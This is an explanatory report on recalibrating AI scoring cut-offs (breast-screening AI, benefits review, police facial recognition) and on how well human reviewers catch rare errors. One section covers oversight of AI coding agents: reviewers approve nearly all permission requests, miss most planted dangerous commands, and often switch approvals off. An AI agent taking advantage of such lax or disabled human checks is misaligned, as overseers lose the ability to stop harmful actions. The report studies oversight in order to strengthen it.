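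After about two weeks, the program was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first reader. The researchers reset the cut-offs, and the program's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Human readers recalled 4.7% at both services during this period, so the program just met the target at one service and was still more than five points above the first reader at the other. The AUC was 0.98 on both the historical and the live cases, so a team that monitored only AUC would have missed the problem.

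Kelly and colleagues think several changes since 2016 contributed, including newer machines, a different mix of cases and human readers who had become more selective. Their historical data support the explanation about machines. The program recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, the model used in Aberdeen, but only 6.3% of those imaged on the older Hologic Lorad Selenia. Two unrelated programs therefore recalled too many women on the same model of machine, so the Aberdeen result is less likely to be specific to Mia.

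The London team caught the problem quickly because it was large. The weekly figures varied so much that a gradual drift would have been much harder to detect.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of a newer version of Mia during real screening in Aberdeen in 2023. If two human readers had decided against recall but Mia disagreed, senior readers reviewed the case. The hospital paused all hardware and software changes to its mammography machines during the study because of the earlier upgrade's effects.

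Kheiron also recommended recalibrating Mia before the study, but time and governance constraints made this impossible, so the team used cut-offs derived from the older images. Mia recommended recall for 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier test. de Vries and colleagues say this could be natural variation or the result of a change to the machine's software before the study began. The increase was small, and the extra readings that Mia prompted found 11 more cancers. But researchers had discovered the problem at this same hospital, and it still could not recalibrate in time, so a hospital that has never seen the problem will probably find it harder to do so.

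### Choosing the new cut-off

Recalibration means choosing a new cut-off that restores the intended result, so someone has to say what that result was. Suppose a benefits agency makes 10,000 decisions a month, of which 400 are wrong. A separate program scores each decision from 0 to 100 for the risk of error, and a caseworker reviews every decision that scores 80 or more. The agency then updates the scoring program and runs both versions on the same month of decisions, whose right answers it has since established.

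| Version and cut-off | Decisions referred | Errors referred | Errors not referred |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *Old version, 80* | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| New version, 80 | 2,000 | 320 | 80 |
| New version, 85 | 1,400 | 290 | 110 |
| New version, 90 | 1,000 | 260 | 140 |
| New version, 95 | 600 | 200 | 200 |

If the agency leaves the cut-off at 80, its caseworkers' workload doubles. It must raise the cut-off to 90 to refer the same share of decisions as before (10%), or to 95 to miss the same share of errors as before (50%). A cut-off of 95 means 400 fewer reviews a month than a cut-off of 90, but 60 more errors that never reach a caseworker.

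The two methods give different cut-offs because the new version ranks cases better, so the agency has to decide who benefits. A cut-off of 90 benefits claimants, because caseworkers see more of the errors for the same workload. A cut-off of 95 saves the agency money but leaves claimants no better protected than before. If the update had made the ranking worse, the agency would have needed more reviews to keep the number of missed errors the same. The two methods give the same cut-off only if the riskiest 1,000 decisions under the new version contain the same number of errors as those under the old one.

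A third method uses the break-even reasoning behind value rules. If a review costs $20, a caseworker corrects 75% of the errors they see and an average error costs $500, a review pays for itself when the chance of an error is above about 5.3%. With the new version, decisions scoring from 85 up to 90 are wrong 7.5% of the time (30 errors in 400 decisions), so they are worth reviewing. Those scoring from 80 up to 85 are wrong 5% of the time (30 in 600), which is below the break-even rate. By this test the right cut-off is 85, and the agency should do more reviews than before the update.

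The score scales used in practice may be too coarse for any of these methods. A hospital that moved from Transpara 1.7 to 2.1 and wanted to keep referring the same share of women would need a cut-off slightly stricter than 10, but 10 is the highest whole-number score. The hospital would have to use the continuous score that the program also produces.

Clinics sometimes choose a cut-off to suit their capacity. In an extended pilot at Hungarian clinics, Mia flagged 11.2% of cases for an extra look. Before live use, according to *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, the clinics moved to a stricter cut-off to fit their workload, and the flagged share fell to 7.4%. The change was deliberate, unlike the jump in Aberdeen, and used a setting the supplier had defined in advance.

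### A dispute over the police cut-off

British police forces have disagreed in practice about what a cut-off should achieve. Officers can compare an image of an unknown suspect with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Software scores the similarity of the faces, and trained staff examine the possible matches that score highly enough. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test this software, version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID.

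Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the laboratory found the program misidentified Black and Asian people and women at significantly higher rates than white men. The same cut-off therefore gave different groups different risks of a false match, even within a single version of the software.

The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the cut-off to reduce the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer potential suspects and got the change reversed. Briefly's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a summary of the same story, says the stricter setting had cut potential matches from 56% to 14%. It also says that at certain settings the program could falsely match Black women almost 100 times as often as white women. The Home Office and the police chiefs would not say what cut-off was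 in use after the reversal.

Although no software update caused this dispute, the benefits agency might face a similar one over what its cut-off should preserve. The forces wanted to keep their supply of leads, while the police chiefs had raised the cut-off to make errors less unequal. The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't settle who was right, because it doesn't show how many of the lost matches were correct. To judge the stricter setting, the police would need to know how many true suspects it missed and how many innocent people it spared.

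The data regulator, the ICO, could not have helped resolve the question because nobody had told it about the bias. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called this disappointing in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

Separate tests of live face-matching, where cameras scan people as they pass, show that a cut-off is closely tied to the software version. Computer Weekly reported that the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between demographic groups when police set version 4 of NEC's NeoFace to a cut-off of 0.6. That result does not support using 0.6 with a later version of NeoFace or with another company's product. The police commissioned a new test for Corsight's Apollo 4, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and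 Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*. On 4 November 2026 the government announced legislation to create an independent watchdog for police use of facial recognition, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

### Which changes should force a recheck?

An organisation should recheck its cut-off after any change that can move the scores, whoever makes the change. These changes include a new version of the scoring program, new equipment or software that supplies its input, and use at a new site or on a new group of people. Most legal rules cover fewer of these changes because they focus on changes to the regulated product.

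In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. If the FDA has already authorised a *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without further submissions, as long as it follows the plan. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods and pass marks for testing each one, and the expected benefits and risks. The FDA issued its final recommendations on these plans in December 2024.

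If a plan's only pass mark is an AUC above a certain level, an update could pass and still make every hospital's cut-off obsolete. A plan could address this by requiring the manufacturer to report how the share of cases referred changes at each cut-off its customers use.

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a *substantial modification*. This is a change made after the system goes on the market that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. For AI in medical devices, this requirement applies from August 2027 at the earliest.

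*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) finds that the American and European approaches centre on the same conditions for updating a model without a new approval. The manufacturer must describe how it collects data and retrains the model, and must monitor quality in real use. But the EU definition does not mention scores or cut-offs. A provider could reasonably conclude that a more accurate version still complies with the Act and has the same purpose, and so treat the update as minor even if it changes which cases go to a person.

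Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments that use automated systems to complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire about a system's risks and safeguards, before launching the system. They must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. They must also test the system's data for unintended bias before launch and monitor its results afterwards. The directive doesn't specify whether a shift in scores counts as a change in functionality. A department also can't update its assessment in response to a change it doesn't know about, although its regular monitoring might reveal the effects.

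None of these rules would clearly have required a recheck in Aberdeen, even if they had applied there. Kheiron had not modified Mia, so there was no changed AI product to submit to the FDA or reassess under the AI Act. The upgrade came from the maker of the mammography machine, which had no particular reason to test it with another company's program. The system's functionality and scope had arguably stayed the same, so under the Canadian approach the hospital would have had to rely on its monitoring.

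Professional guidance goes further than the law. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of programs that read tissue samples, says any change to scanners, staining, workflow or software requires an impact assessment and, where warranted, a new validation. It also calls for a documented version number, a named approver and a way to return to the previous version. The UK's Royal College of Radiologists (RCR) recommends that hospital departments make one person responsible for monitoring each program after it goes live. That person would need to know about upgrades to the scanners as well as the program.

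Suppliers often run their programs on remote servers, where they can install a new version without the customer noticing. A contract can require notice, but the customer should also be able to detect a change. If the customer stores the program's version and the input equipment's version with every score, its staff can trace a sudden jump in referrals to a particular update. The Aberdeen researchers could identify the cause because the image files recorded the machine's software version.

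If the supplier gives notice, the organisation can run both versions on the same recent cases before it switches. This immediately shows how the share of cases referred for review would change and which cases would cross the cut-off, even if nobody knows the right answers. Finding out whether the new version misses more errors takes longer, because the organisation needs enough cases where it has confirmed the right answer. Until then, it can keep running both versions and have a person review every case that either one refers.

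## Do human reviewers still catch errors when errors become rare?

A threshold determines how often people review decisions, but not how well they review them. In the examples so far, reviewers catch 80% of the wrong decisions they see, both before and after an upgrade. In practice, the catch rate may fall. Reviewers can miss an error because errors have become rare, because they trust the program, or because they have too many cases to read properly. Each of these is more likely when the program is more accurate and handles more cases.

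A fall in reviewers' catch rate lets more errors through when they review more of the work. In the earlier example, the upgraded program makes 30,000 errors a year. If staff review a random 10% of decisions and their catch rate falls from 80% to 70%, escaped errors rise only from 27,600 to 27,900, because most errors never reach a reviewer. If staff review every decision, the same fall raises escaped errors from 6,000 to 9,000.

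An upgrade can also lower the catch rate by removing obvious errors and leaving subtle ones, even if the reviewers don't change. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists how detectable errors are among the conditions for effective human oversight, along with the reviewer's ability and the means to intervene.

### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with volunteers who searched images somewhat like airport baggage scans. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports that those volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

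Experts also miss more abnormalities when abnormalities are rare. Researchers showed photographs of cervical cells to cytologists, who examine such cells for a living. A group in Boston missed 17% of the abnormal images when half the images were abnormal, and 30% when abnormal ones were rare (2% or 5%). A group in South Wales, who saw different images, missed 27% when abnormal images were common and 42% when they were rare.

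These were tests, and people might be more careful with real patients. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) therefore describes an experiment in a working clinic. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible to someone expecting to find cancer.

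The six radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study, so the rarity of cancer was not the only difference between the two settings. Evans and colleagues reply that the radiologists should, if anything, have been more motivated when the patients seemed real.

Human reviewers need a certain amount of evidence before they call a case wrong, and this works like a score cut-off. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that this cut-off rises sharply when the targets people are looking for are rare. People's ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report more extreme shifts in the cut-off, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true average shift may be smaller than the published one.

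This distinction helps explain why a 2003 radiology experiment found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy. The experiment measured accuracy by AUC, which doesn't change if readers only demand more evidence. When the researchers reanalysed their data, they found changes in the readers' confidence that were consistent with a higher personal cut-off.

Fleck and Mitroff raise a different objection. They asked 20 young adults to find tools among photographs of other objects, and let half of them reverse their previous answer. Without that option, misses rose from 10% to 31% as the share of images with a tool fell from 50% to 2%. With it, misses rose only from 4% to 10%, which was not statistically significant. Many of the volunteers had evidently seen the tool but pressed the wrong key out of habit. They took less than three seconds per answer on average, whereas a radiologist typically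 spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. An undo button might therefore help someone who approves payments quickly, but it would probably do little for a caseworker who spends ten minutes on a claim.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of images. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute the misses mainly to lapses of attention. Experts still disagree about why people miss rare targets, and the right remedy depends partly on the cause.

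Most of the experiments compare targets that appear about 50% of the time with targets that appear 2% to 5% of the time, and none directly measures what happens when a program's error rate falls from 2% to 1%. Data from an airport-scanning game suggest that detection can keep falling at much lower rates. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players spotted 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players weren't trained screeners, and some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise.

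If the catch rate falls with the error rate, the break-even payment under a value rule rises faster than the earlier calculation implied. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would be $50,000 instead of $25,000 if the catch rate had halved to 40%.

Reviewers of benefit claims or loan refusals may be less prone to the effect than laboratory volunteers, because they seldom learn immediately whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments that gave feedback after every image. When targets are rare, most feedback confirms that there was no target, so people learn to expect none.

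In some classification experiments without feedback, people widened their idea of what belongs in a category as examples of it became rare. A reviewer who hardly ever sees a wrong decision might likewise start to "correct" sound ones. Visual searches without feedback haven't reliably produced this effect, but an agency whose reviewers judge matters of degree, such as whether an applicant's evidence is adequate, should check for unnecessary corrections as well as missed errors.

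Targeted selection should help, because reviewers who see errors in one case in five, as in the earlier benefits example, have less reason to assume that a case is correct.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the program didn't flag. Unlike the prevalence effect, automation bias can occur even when the program is often wrong.

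The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research by an international group of experts, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort. People with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer mistakes, but this is a correlation because attitudes were not randomised. Many review screens therefore probably lower the catch rate, because they let staff approve a decision with one click but require a written reason to change it.

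The evidence is weaker for professionals doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had paid online workers to do tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that did not detect bias had all used experts on tasks that matched their work. An agency should therefore be wary of applying a figure from online volunteers to its trained caseworkers.

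Professionals who use their own judgment can still leave bad decisions uncorrected. The EDPS describes field experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from a program designed to reduce bias, and others from a program that wasn't. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

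### Overload, and how people review AI agents and code

Some of the largest recent datasets on human review come from software development, where people approve the actions of AI *agents*, programs that carry out a task by editing files and running commands. Anthropic, which sells an agent called Claude Code, reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of the requests for permission to take a single action.

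Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

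Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making that automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome of the comparison. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, rarity and trust in the agent may explain much of the low catch rate. The decline over a session is better evidence of overload, although the testers who got through more than 50 requests may just have been the ones who clicked faster.

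Many users respond to the volume of approval requests by turning them off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent act without approvals in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. In the August 2026 data, 62% of users had at some point switched off the permission system or told the agent to stop asking before it ran shell commands. This may be reasonable for someone whose agent has performed well for months, but the approval rate then covers only the requests that users still receive.

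Reviewers of finished code report similar pressure. LeadDev, a publisher for software managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit sponsored the survey. It sells AI code review, so it benefits from the impression that people can't keep up. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software for 45% of respondents. Half said each developer now submits at least 25% more changes than before AI tools, and 67% said the changes had grown in size.

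Yet 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it goes into the product. But only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, while 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail. The survey recorded opinions and did not measure how many faults reviewers missed. Most of the organisations couldn't have supplied that number, as only 22% of respondents said theirs tracked defects that reached users.

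### What a low override rate can mean

The *override rate* is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes. Organisations can collect it cheaply, and Colorado's new rules count past overrides as evidence of independent judgement. But it depends on the program as well as the reviewer:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × w,

where e and c are the error rate and catch rate for the reviewed cases, and w is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes.

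Suppose two offices each override 0.9% of the program decisions they review, and neither ever changes a correct one. In the first, the program gets 1% of decisions wrong and reviewers catch 90% of the errors. In the second, the program gets 3% wrong and reviewers catch 30%. After review, 0.1% of decisions are still wrong in the first office and 2.1% in the second, so two offices with the same override rate can differ 21-fold in the share of errors they leave uncorrected among reviewed decisions.

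Spanish police use a program called VioGén to assess the risk of further domestic violence. The EDPS cites an external audit which found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure could mean that the program was right 95% of the time and officers changed only its mistakes, which would be good practice, or that they accepted whatever appeared on the screen, which would be alarming.

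Changes in approval rates over time are equally hard to interpret. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published earlier in 2026, reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests. In the August figures, the rate was 97%. The agent may have improved, or its users may have become less careful. Users may also have changed which kinds of action the agent asks about.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed before starting work, and 3% of its requests to take single actions. Anthropic sees this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. They probably do, but a user can reject a safe plan because they prefer a different one. The two percentages therefore measure different kinds of judgement, and comparing them doesn't establish whether reviewers still catch errors when errors are rare.

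### Seeded errors

*Seeded errors* are wrong cases with known answers that an organisation mixes into its reviewers' ordinary work. They measure c directly. If each of the two imaginary offices planted 100 wrong decisions, reviewers in the first would correct about 90 and those in the second about 30. Anthropic's dangerous command was also a seeded error. Users refused only 13.6% of the planted commands, and careful users would have refused far more. The 97% approval rate alone could not show this, because careful users might also approve that many of a safe agent's commands.

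An organisation should plant some correct decisions too, as Evans and colleagues did with their 50 normal mammograms. Otherwise a reviewer who rejects nearly everything would get an excellent score.

Airports have the most established system, *threat image projection*, which adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag. Screeners learn immediately afterwards that it was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that many countries require the system, and that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

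Seeding can mislead if the planted errors are easier to spot than the program's own. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a measure of this for software security:

ρ = miss rate on the program's own errors ÷ miss rate on independently seeded errors.

If reviewers miss 40% of the program's own errors and 20% of the seeded ones, ρ is 2, and the seeded test has overstated their catch rate (80% instead of 60%). Ghanem argues that a reviewer who reads the program's verdict before forming a view no longer provides an independent check, which would push ρ up. To calculate ρ, an organisation needs some cases where a separate investigation has found the program's real mistakes. It can then reuse those mistakes as its next seeds, so that the test resembles the real work. (Using the result to correct an estimated error rate is a further step, covered later.)

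A test also needs enough seeded errors to measure the catch rate precisely. With 100 seeded errors and a catch rate of about 70%, the margin of error is roughly nine percentage points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish the two offices, but not to be confident that a catch rate has fallen from 80% to 70%. Evans and colleagues' radiologists each saw about eight of the 100 inserted cases, some of which were normal, and that is far too few to judge any individual.

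The evidence is more mixed on whether seeding makes people more attentive. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with known answers and feedback to every 250 ordinary ones improved detection of the real targets without a significant rise in false alarms. It made no difference whether the extra trials came in one block or, for a second group, at random intervals. But when people searched for two different letters, detection improved mainly for the letter that appeared more often in the extra trials. Seeding only arithmetic mistakes may therefore do little to help an agency's reviewers notice a forged payslip.

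Other results are less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found in an experiment that inserting such test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

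The number of seeds needed also differs greatly between the two purposes. Becker and colleagues' scattered test trials made up a sixth of everything the students saw and raised the overall share of targets from 10% to 25%. Evans and colleagues deliberately kept their seeds rare to avoid changing the radiologists' behaviour. An agency with 100,000 reviews a year could measure its catch rate with a few hundred seeds, but making seeds a sixth of everything its reviewers see would take 20,000 extra reviews.

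Seeding is also hard to run safely. Evans and colleagues had to invent patient names and records and stop the inserted cases from producing official reports. A benefits agency would need to make sure no planted refusal reached a claimant.

### Judging first, and doing less at a time

Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the program's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance on the program, whereas explanations of the program's answer can increase it unless they make the answer easy to verify. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on automation bias among pathologists, describes a measure of how often people abandon a correct first answer after seeing a wrong one from a program. An agency can calculate this only if it has stored the reviewer's first answer.

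The method is slow because the reviewer has to work through every case from the beginning, so it suits decisions that can wait. It also does not reduce the prevalence effect.

Caseload limits are the natural answer to overload. The next section describes the most direct tests of them, which are experiments on how many cervical slides a screener can read. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is a reason to try shorter sessions, but Anthropic did not test whether a break restores attention. More time per case may not be enough when errors are rare. Wolfe and colleagues found that a forced delay before each answer did not eliminate the prevalence effect. In other experiments, people searched no more thoroughly when an eye-tracker showed them which parts of an image they hadn't yet looked at.

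There is less evidence for rotating reviewers. The EDPS proposes it to keep overseers impartial towards the organisation they check, but gives no figures for its effect on missed errors. Moving staff between tasks might reduce the mind wandering that Dewis and colleagues describe, but it could also put less experienced people on difficult cases. An agency could test the effect by comparing catch rates on seeded errors before and after a change of shift.

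Organisations can also ask people to check fewer things. CodeRabbit now releases most low-risk changes to its own software without human review, its chief executive told Kerner. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces. If an engineer releases risky changes without requesting review, a person checks that engineer's work until their record improves.

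## What happened where the law fixed the share that people must check?

Two American rules have long required a second review of a fixed share of decisions. One requires a recheck of 10% of negative cervical slides, and the other requires the Social Security Administration to review at least half of the disability claims that state agencies approve. In both cases a person makes the first decision, so neither is a direct test of human checks on software. But the percentages stayed the same while the technology, the caseload and the error rate changed, and the results are unusually well documented.

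### Cervical screening and the limit of 100 slides

A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells that a screener examines under a microscope for signs of cancer or changes that could lead to it. In November 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on several women whose tests had missed disease. In *Determining Workload with GYN Cytology Automated Screening Devices*, Birdsong (2012) told a federal advisory committee that screeners at some of the laboratories involved had been reading about 200 slides a day or more, all by eye. Ann Moriarty, a pathologist interviewed for *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010), said some employers paid by the case or set quotas.

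Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments in 1988, and regulations under the Act followed in 1993. The section *Standard: Cytology* requires a second person to re-examine at least 10% of negative cases before the laboratory reports the results. The laboratory picks these cases at random but must include some from patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. A senior member of staff must also confirm every abnormal result.

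The regulations also limit speed. No one may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and examining 100 must take at least eight hours, an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who screens for four hours may examine up to 50. The slide limit is meant to prevent mistakes by giving people enough time, while the 10% rule catches some mistakes afterwards.

The limit of 100 had little evidence behind it. Birdsong says a limit was clearly necessary, but there were no robust data. In the presentation *Cytology Workload Issues* (2016), Gutierrez, an FDA official, attributes the number to expert consensus.

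The regulations require a supervisor to set a personal limit for each screener, at or below the maximum. The supervisor must base it partly on the results of the 10% recheck and reassess it every six months. But Robert Bredt, who inspected laboratories for the College of American Pathologists, told Paxton he estimated that 95% to 99% of screeners had the maximum as their limit.

One reason may be that the recheck reveals little about any one screener. Suppose a screener passes 8,000 slides as negative in six months, and 40 of them are abnormal. A random tenth contains about four of the 40, and a second reader who catches 75% of abnormal slides finds three. If the screener had missed twice as many, the second reader would find about six. But a supervisor could easily see three in one half-year and six in the next by chance, even if the screener's accuracy had not changed.

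### How imaging devices doubled the limit

In 2003 the FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans each slide and selects 22 small fields for the screener to look at. The FocalPoint GS, a rival device approved in 2008, selects 10. If the screener sees nothing wrong in these fields, the slide is negative and nobody has to look at the rest. If anything looks abnormal, the screener examines the whole slide, which laboratories call a full manual review.

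The FDA set a limit of 200 slides a day for the ThinPrep device and 170 for the FocalPoint device. It based them on the manufacturers' trials, in which few people screened for a whole day. Elsheikh's *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force* gives the trial figures. The fastest of the eight screeners in the ThinPrep trial had a rate of 230 slides per eight-hour day but worked an average of only 4.2 hours, so this person read about 121 slides a day. At the site where people screened for 7.8 hours a day, the average was 109. In the FocalPoint trial, no one averaged more than five hours, and the fastest screener's rate of 172 slides a day was extrapolated from 4.8 hours of work. The limit of 170 was therefore close to the extrapolated rate of the fastest person in the trial.

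Extrapolation assumes that people work as well in the eighth hour as in the first. The trials also left out the time that screeners normally spend checking patients' records and entering results. Elsheikh calculates that 200 slides in eight hours allows 144 seconds per slide. Handling and computer work take 91 of those seconds, leaving 53 to examine 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds per field.

The 10% recheck requirement stayed the same throughout. A laboratory that went from 100 to 200 slides a day per screener still had to recheck a tenth of its negatives, even if each screener had much less time to find abnormal cells.

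### Counting slides by halves

The devices' labels gave the limits but no clear method of counting, so it was unclear whether a slide counted once or twice if a screener looked at the selected fields and then examined the whole slide. According to Paxton, federal inspectors counted differently from the College's inspectors, who accepted up to 200 slides as long as the laboratory kept separate records for imaged and manual work.

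In July 2010 the FDA issued a common method. A slide counts as 0.5 if the screener looks only at the selected fields, 1 if the screener does only a full manual review, and 1.5 if the screener does both. The total may not exceed 100 a day. For a screener who uses an imaging device for every slide,

counted slides = N × (0.5 + r),

where N is the number of slides and r the share that also gets a full review. Suppose a screener reads 100 slides and fully reviews 20 of them. The other 80 count as 40 and the 20 count as 30, which makes 70. The screener could read about 142 slides that day before reaching the limit.

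This method is fairer than counting every slide as one, because a full review takes longer. But it gives a busy screener a reason to avoid full reviews, since each one uses as much of the daily allowance as two more slides on which the screener sees only the selected fields. A screener who fully reviews 3% of slides, the lowest rate Elsheikh found in published studies, can screen up to about 188 a day. Bredt told Paxton that some in the profession thought a full review should add less than a whole slide to the count, because the screener already has an impression of the case from the selected fields.

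The FDA also warned laboratories never to use the maximum as a target. Moriarty had heard rumours of employers who told staff to finish 200 slides before going home, though she knew of no one who did this.

### Two experiments on workload

Elsheikh describes two experiments on what happens when screeners speed up. Each involved three screeners. The first experiment used ThinPrep and lasted eight weeks, and the second used FocalPoint and lasted six. The screeners began at their usual pace, then worked as fast as they could without sacrificing quality, and finally aimed for 15% more than that. In the first experiment, the organisers told them that they had no quota and should not let quality suffer.

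In the ThinPrep experiment, screeners' average workload rose from 87 slides a day to 118, while the share they called abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%. In the FocalPoint experiment, the average rose from about 77 to 114 and the abnormal share fell from 15.5% to 10.5%. The FocalPoint screeners therefore reported about 12 abnormal slides a day even when they read about 37 more slides in total.

Some of the lost findings may not have been missed disease. Most of the fall in the ThinPrep experiment was in slides with atypical cells of uncertain significance, which dropped from 6.7% of slides to 4.9%. The share of these that tested positive for human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer, rose from 47.6% to 58.6%. Elsheikh infers that hurried screeners wanted stronger evidence before calling a slide abnormal, as people do when abnormalities are rare.

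The same figures suggest that the harm was smaller than the total implies. If the HPV results are representative, HPV-positive atypical slides fell only from about 3.2 to 2.9 per 100 slides read, so most of the lost atypical findings were in women without the virus, whose risk is low. However, Elsheikh also reports a decline in findings of high-grade lesions, the changes most likely to become cancer, and this decline is much harder to dismiss.

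Both experiments counted every slide as one. Under the 2010 method, the FocalPoint screeners' workload looks quite different:

| FocalPoint experiment | Usual pace | Fastest pace |
|---|---:|---:|
| Slides read per day | 76.7 | 114.1 |
| Slides with full manual review | 38% | 19% |
| Slides counted under the 2010 method | 67 | 79 |
| Minutes spent on the selected fields, per slide | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Slides called abnormal | 15.5% | 10.5% |

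The screeners read 49% more slides, but their counted workload rose by only about 17% because the share of slides they reviewed in full halved. That workload, 79, was still well below the legal limit of 100, although they reported a third fewer abnormalities per slide. A laboratory could have complied with the limit every day without noticing any problem.

Six people are a small sample, and neither experiment had a comparison group that kept to its usual pace. Elsheikh concedes that the screeners might have adapted with more time or with feedback on their mistakes. But the organisers chose screeners who performed well, and two laboratories with different devices got similar results. An earlier comparison of manual and ThinPrep screening also supports these findings. The device consistently improved detection of high-grade lesions at 60 to 103 slides a day, but not at higher rates.

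### The 2011 proposal and what became of it

In September 2011, an American Society of Cytopathology task force chaired by Elsheikh proposed new limits for image-assisted screening. It recommended that a laboratory's average should not exceed 70 slides per screener per day under the 2010 counting method, and that no one should screen for more than seven hours. The FocalPoint screeners would have met the 70-slide limit at their usual pace but exceeded it at their fastest.

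The task force also proposed that laboratories give a full manual review to at least 15% of slides or twice the share they find abnormal, whichever is greater. A laboratory that finds 5% of slides abnormal would have to review 15% in full, and one that finds 12% would have to review 24%. This would stop screeners from gaining speed by skipping full reviews.

The weakness is that screeners who report fewer abnormalities would have to do fewer full reviews. In the FocalPoint experiment, twice the abnormal share was 31% at the usual pace and 21% at the fastest, so the proposal would have required fewer full reviews at the fastest pace. The 15% minimum limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

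Four professional societies endorsed the recommendations. Birdsong, who presented the profession's case in 2012, wanted regulators to be able to change the limits within a reasonable time when good new evidence appeared. He added that HPV vaccination would make abnormalities rarer, which might make screeners more likely to miss them. Gill, a consultant, told the same committee that almost any lower limit would be an improvement, but that changing the numbers would not be enough (*Automated Cytology Workload*, 2012).

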